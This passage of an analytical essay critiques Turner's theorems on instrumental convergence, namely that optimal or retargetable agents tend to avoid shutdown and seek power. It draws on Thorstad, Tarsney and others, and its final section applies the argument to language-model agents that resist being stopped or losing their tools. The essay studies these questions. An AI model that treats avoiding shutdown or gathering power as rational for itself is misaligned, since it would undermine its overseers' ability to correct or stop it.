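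A similar problem arises even when nobody disputes the model. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states. The agent can move around Dreamland but never leave, and it does harmless things there, such as counting sheep. If the network is large enough, the theorems imply that most reward functions favour entering it. In the example, engineers have built these states, so Turner can't object that they are imaginary.

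Thorstad argues that this leaves Turner and his colleagues with two unattractive options. They can accept that most agents would go to Dreamland, which would give us an easy way to make them harmless. Or they can say that a sophisticated agent would value all its states about equally, but then we can no longer predict by counting states whether the agent will avoid shutdown. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for the second answer. It is much like Turner's reply about the log, since both rely on goals that ignore differences between states.

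Turner's answer to the action log therefore depends mainly on the choice of reward distribution. The interface argument excludes only a log that the agent doesn't receive, and many language-model agents do receive one. Turner writes that once we know the two encodings, the tendencies of optimal policies "are not subjective". But knowing the encodings isn't enough. In the shutdown example, an agent with the same encodings and environment favours shutdown with probability 1/2 or 1/3, depending on which goals we consider likely. Turner's four steps do include a distribution over rewards, and on AXRP a few months later he stressed the importance of "the interface through which you specify the objective", which is not the interface in his post.

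## What the defense leaves open about the goals of trained agents

Even when everyone agrees on an agent's MDP model, using the theorems to predict what it will do requires a distribution over rewards. Turner says little in the 2021 post about where to get one. He worked on this later, and some of his findings weaken the original defence.

### Goals about histories

Turner asked what happens if goals don't have to be about states. In one of his examples, an agent looks at a black-and-white image through a webcam and flips one pixel at each step. If it flips pixel 1 first, it "dies", and nothing it does later changes the image. If it flips pixel 2 first, it stays in control.

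In a small version with four pixels and three moves, an agent that first flips pixel 2 has two moves left with four choices each, so it can produce 16 different sequences of images. If it flips pixel 1 first, it can produce only one. If a goal can give any value to any sequence of images, the best of the 17 is one in which the agent survives in 16 cases out of 17.

For a patient agent with rewards over states, only the last observation matters. In Turner's MDP version, each observation also shows whether the agent is alive or dead. The surviving agent can then end on any of seven images marked "alive", while the dead agent can end only on one frozen image marked "dead". If goals can also depend on the agent's moves, the dead agent has 16 possible histories too, since it can still choose moves that do nothing.

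| What a goal can depend on | Outcomes after pixel 1 | Outcomes after pixel 2 | Share of goals that favour survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| All actions and images | 16 | 16 | 1/2 |
| All images | 1 | 16 | 16/17 |
| The last image, marked "alive" or "dead" | 1 | 7 | 7/8 |

Turner therefore calls instrumental convergence nonexistent in the first setting, strong in the second and moderate in the third. The gap between the last two grows quickly with the number of moves. With 50 moves, the surviving agent can produce about 3 × 10²⁹ sequences of images but only eight different last images.

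Ignoring actions brings the tendency back because it rules out the swaps that balanced the first setting. There, we can take any goal that favours dying and swap the value of its best "dead" history with that of a "living" one. The result favours survival, and the same swap works in the other direction, so goals that favour dying balance those that favour survival. But if goals must ignore actions, all 16 dead histories need the same value, because their images are identical. Swapping the value of just one of them with that of a living history would give different values to dead histories that look the same, which is not permitted.

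This argument applies to deterministic environments. Turner doubted that anything interesting would happen in random ones, but he did not work out that case. He also noted that including the agent's previous action in its next observation turns the second setting into the first, which again adds the action log, this time through the interface. He accepted Ofer's argument that a time-reversible world is basically in the first setting if the agent sees all of it, although the tendency can return if the agent sees only part.

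### Features instead of states

Engineers reward a Pac-Man agent for eating dots and a football program for scoring touchdowns, rather than writing a separate reward for each of a trillion states. Shuffling these rewards among the states mostly produces goals that no engineer would specify, so Turner came to think it unrealistic to assume that every permutation is available. He turned to featurised rewards, which depend only on chosen features of a state.

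His example is a tiny gridworld in which a patient agent starts in the middle. It can settle on either of two squares to the left or on any of three to the right. With a separate reward for each square, the theorems guarantee that at least half of the permutations favour going right. (With IID rewards, right beats left with probability 3/5.)

Now suppose the reward depends only on the shape under the agent. There is a triangle on the left, a circle and a star on the right, and a blank square on each side. If the three shapes have different weights and at least one is positive, the agent heads for the shape with the largest weight. That shape is on the right in four of the six ways of assigning the weights, so the guarantee rises from 1/2 to 2/3, although the squares and moves have not changed. If all the weights are negative, the agent prefers a blank square and can find one in either direction.

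In another of Turner's gridworlds, the features are the agent's coordinates, and the reward is a weighted sum of x and y. Going right leads to (1, 1) and going left leads to (−1, −1). If the weights are −1 and −2, the left end is worth 3 and the right end −3, and swapping the weights doesn't change either value. No permutation of these weights favours going right, even though the two sides are mirror images, so the theorems guarantee nothing here.

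Turner gives a condition that is enough for the theorems to carry over to features. Let f(s) be the features of state s, let σ be a symmetry that relabels the states, and let τ be a relabelling of the features. The condition is

$$\tau(f(s))=f(\sigma(s))$$

Describing a state by its features and then swapping features must give the same result as swapping states and then describing them. The shapes meet this condition because swapping the triangle's square with the star's gives the same result as swapping the two names. The coordinates don't, because the mirror symmetry takes (−1, −1) to (1, 1), while swapping x and y leaves (−1, −1) unchanged.

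Features can also weaken the tendency. If the raw rewards favour survival by 1,000 to 1, a reward that depends only on whether the agent is alive or dead can reduce this to 1 to 1. Adam's three-state Pac-Man gave the same even split. Turner could reject it as a description of the ordinary game, but that objection doesn't apply when it describes a goal, because an engineer can choose to reward only survival or only death.

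In Turner's StarCraft example, an agent's reward is a weighted sum of the resources it holds at the end of the game. If any weight is positive, a good training process teaches it to gather that resource and stay in the game. If all the weights are negative, it learns to discard its resources and has no reason to avoid losing. The behavior we should expect therefore depends on which weights are likely. Positive weights are surely more common, but we know that from how people design rewards, not from the game's states.

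Turner's argument requires that whenever a plausible goal favours the smaller set of outcomes, the relevant swapped versions of that goal are also plausible. He thought that our ways of specifying goals are expressive enough for this to hold in the cases that matter. He may be right, but this is an additional empirical claim that the interface argument does not support.

### Retargetable training

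The original theorems are about optimal policies, which no one expects a real training process to find. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, dropped this requirement, along with the requirement that the agent sees the whole state. They consider any procedure that takes a parameter θ, such as a reward function, and produces outcomes with certain probabilities. The procedure is "retargetable" from a set of outcomes A to a set B if there is a permutation φ such that, for every θ,

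$$p(A\mid\theta)>p(B\mid\theta)\;\Rightarrow\;p(A\mid\varphi\cdot\theta)<p(B\mid\varphi\cdot\theta)$$

So at least as many variants of each parameter favour B as favour A. If there are n suitable permutations that all give different results, at least n times as many variants favour B as favour A.

Suppose Pac-Man can die immediately, reach a cherry or reach an apple, and these outcomes have utilities of 10, 5 and 0 in some order. A player that maximises utility picks death in two of the six arrangements and fruit in the other four. A player that picks an outcome at random also counts as retargetable towards the fruit, because it is more likely to pick fruit than death in every arrangement, but a player that always runs into the ghost does not.

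Three things therefore replace the MDP model: a list of outcomes, a set of parameters that we may permute, and the procedure that connects them. The choice of outcomes can reverse the prediction even when the environment stays the same. Turner and Tadepalli discuss *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player explores a temple full of traps. Suppose the player dies unless its first move is down. If we can retarget the procedure over first moves, it tends to choose one of the other four moves, and the player dies, but if we can retarget it over later outcomes, it tends to choose down, and the player lives.

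Turner and Tadepalli think retargeting over final outcomes is more useful in practice and more worrying. That seems fair, but it is a judgement about what people will want from AI systems.

The learning algorithm matters too. If the reward depends on the screen at step 1,000, a perfect planner will usually leave the first room, because far more screens are possible outside it. If the reward is a weighted count of keys, swords, torches and amulets, an algorithm must find the way out before a change of weights can make it leave. DQN, an early deep-learning method for Atari games, explores too poorly to find it. Turner and Tadepalli expect Go-Explore, a later algorithm that solved the game, to be much more retargetable. Both algorithms face the same MDP with the same optimal policies, so the MDP alone can't explain the difference.

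Turner and Tadepalli did not see how to apply their generalised result to partially observable environments with infinitely many states. A commenter showed that comparisons based on "most" parameters can form a cycle. Suppose three goals score options 1, 2 and 3 as (1, 3, 2), (2, 1, 3) and (3, 2, 1). Two of the three goals prefer option 1 to option 2, two prefer 2 to 3, and two prefer 3 to 1. The commenter thought that the main power-seeking results probably avoid this problem, but the example is a reason not to read "most goals favour B" as a ranking of the options.

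### Turner's change of mind

Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, had told Turner in a forum discussion that "thinking about optimal policies at all is misguided". Ngo argued that the optimal policy in anything like the real world would be impossibly complex and need infinite computing power. We can say useful things about a program that plays StarCraft without knowing what perfect play looks like. Ngo also thought the goals a network learns might be very different from the reward functions used to train it.

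Turner disagreed at the time, comparing his theory to a physicist's spherical cow, a simple model to which one can add realistic details later. Ngo answered that this cow had infinite weight, so the theory seemed to predict that it would roll downhill but really predicted that it would swallow the hill. Turner replied that if we can see that most goals do better without shutdown, a superintelligent agent can see it too, even if it falls short of optimal. But he supposed that the MDP for the real world represents shutdown as a single terminal state, which is the kind of assumption his critics had questioned.

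In a note he later added to one of his replies, Turner wrote that Ngo had been "very right", that failing to listen was "a serious error", and that the error had made his own work much less impactful. The note is undated, but Turner's public list of mistakes gives 25 July 2022 for a closely related one, "not realizing that reward is not the optimization target", so the note is probably from that time or later. By this he means that reward adjusts a network during training, much as a learning rate does, and the trained network need not be trying to get reward.

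In the same note, he still said that the theorems offer interesting insights into "internal utility functions over an internal planning ontology", meaning utility functions over the categories an agent itself uses to represent outcomes when it plans. Turner and Tadepalli had similarly speculated that a very capable agent might pursue internal goals over its own model of the environment, and that different rewards in training would produce different goals.

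Turner doesn't say so, but it seems to follow that we should count the states that the agent's learned world model distinguishes. The interface does not determine these states. Two robots could have the same camera, motors and surroundings but different training. Suppose both distinguish three outcomes in which they stay on. The first has a single category for being off, while the second distinguishes being off with the job done, half done or not started, and can choose among these. With IID goals over the categories, shutdown is best with probability 1/4 for the first robot and 1/2 for the second.

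If this inference is right, the reversal considerably weakens the 2021 post. The post used "model" to mean the environment as the interface presents it, regardless of how the agent itself represents the world. Now the number of states depends on the agent's representation. That number is still a fact about the agent rather than the analyst's choice, which is consistent with the spirit of Turner's reply. But researchers can't determine it from the design. They would have to look for it inside the network, which may not contain a neat list of states.

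### Do the theorems reach real agents?

In 2022 Ofer listed several cases in which the original theorems generally don't or may not apply: environments with randomness, state graphs with cycles (other than terminal states that lead back to themselves), and states from which the agent can take a reversible action. Ofer also complained that readers must get through about 20 definitions to learn what the theorems do prove, and that informal statements made the theorems sound more general than they are.

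The paper's conditions support much of this. In Thorstad's restatement, the result about preserving options requires that the states beyond the two actions be unreachable by any other action. If an agent can go left, come back and try a third door, the states behind that door are reachable both by going left first and by going straight through the door, so the condition fails. The result about average reward still allows cycles, since it compares long-run patterns, but it doesn't determine which step a patient agent takes first if the agent can undo that step without loss.

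The theorems require one set of futures to contain an exact copy of another, and randomness can prevent this. If one action leads to a 70–30 gamble and another leads to a choice among certain outcomes, the second set doesn't contain a copy of the first, however many outcomes it includes. Turner acknowledged that not all environments have the right symmetries, but added that most of the ones "we think about" seem to. This claim is weaker than it sounds because people tend to think about small deterministic grids.

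Thorstad raises a more basic doubt about counting permutations. Suppose an agent values shutdown at 3 and every other outcome at 2 or less. Swapping those values among the outcomes may produce many agents that avoid shutdown, but this agent acts on its actual values and will shut down. The count matters only if the agent could easily have ended up with the other values. Thorstad compares this with a person who values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. If we add blackmail and murder to the options, most permutations favour a crime, but the person is no more likely to commit one.

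Retargetability gives a partial answer. If engineers can redirect a training process by changing the reward, the permuted goals are possible results of that process, not just rearranged numbers. But retargetability doesn't show how often engineers would train an agent to avoid shutdown, even if they could, or whether training aimed at good behaviour would produce such an agent by accident.

Thorstad also distinguishes the claim that power would help an agent from the claim that the agent will pursue it regardless of the consequences. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he has other values. Turner and colleagues only conjectured that their agents would gather resources to the detriment of others. An agent with high POWER is well placed to achieve its goals, but those goals might be harmless, such as saving the whales.

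Tarsney (2025) is more sympathetic in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finding some truth in the idea that power is a convergent goal. Tarsney considers agents that maximise expected utility and draws their utilities at random in a way that treats all outcomes alike. One path gives more power than another if it offers every probability distribution over outcomes that the other offers, and others as well. An agent with random utilities is more likely than not to take the path that gives more power. If that path's set of distributions extends beyond the other's in every direction, the agent takes it with probability 1.

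Few real choices are so clear, because most actions close off some possibilities and open others. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of options and still predict what random agents tend to choose. His proof uses an example with three outcomes. One path lets the agent rule out an outcome and leaves equal chances of the other two. The other path lets it raise one outcome's probability to 3/5, with 1/5 for each of the rest. An agent that likes two outcomes (utility 1) and hates the third (utility 0) gets 1 from the first path and 4/5 from the second. An agent that likes only one outcome gets 1/2 and 3/5. Both paths treat the three outcomes alike, so the better path depends on how many outcomes the agent likes, not which ones.

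Tarsney thinks his positive results are more informative about agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, since almost any goal is easier to achieve if you can bring about nearly anything. He does not argue that real agents' goals are close to random. His treatment of survival also depends on how outcomes are described. He counts survival as a gain in power because a surviving agent can get the same results as a dead one by doing nothing. That works only if the descriptions of outcomes leave out whether the agent survived, an idealisation he partly acknowledges.

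### An agent that reads its own words

Language models aren't particularly agentic on their own, as Tarsney notes, but they can become agents when a program carries out their plans and feeds back the results. In the simplest decision process for such an agent, the state is all the text so far, and the action is the next piece of text. The program adds that piece to the state, followed by whatever a tool returns.

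Under Turner's interface test, the policy's past outputs clearly belong in the state and form a real action log, because the policy receives them. The implications for shutdown depend on how the shutdown works.

Suppose the agent has ten two-way choices left, nothing is random, and the transcript ends if an operator stops the program. Shutdown then leads to one possible transcript and continuing leads to 1,024, so if rewards over final transcripts are IID, shutdown is best with probability 1/1,025. If the operator only takes away the agent's tools and lets it go on writing, it can produce 1,024 transcripts with or without the tools, so losing them is best with probability 1/2. An agent with goals drawn this way would usually avoid shutdown but would be as likely to give up its tools as to keep them, which is not really the behaviour that worries people about AI agents.

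A more realistic reward might depend on whether a program the agent wrote passes its tests, or on the final contents of some files. Suppose the agent can use its tools to change the files into any of nine new versions, and without tools the files stay as they are. With IID rewards over the ten versions, at most one goal in ten favours losing the tools. Only the goals differ from before, since the agent's inputs and outputs are the same.

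The log may also be incomplete. When it gets too long, the surrounding program may replace early messages with a summary, so different histories can lead to the same input. Under Turner's rule, an engineer who shortens the summaries changes the MDP model but not the network. If the network has learned a goal involving the files, there is no obvious reason why shorter summaries should make it more or less likely to give up its tools.
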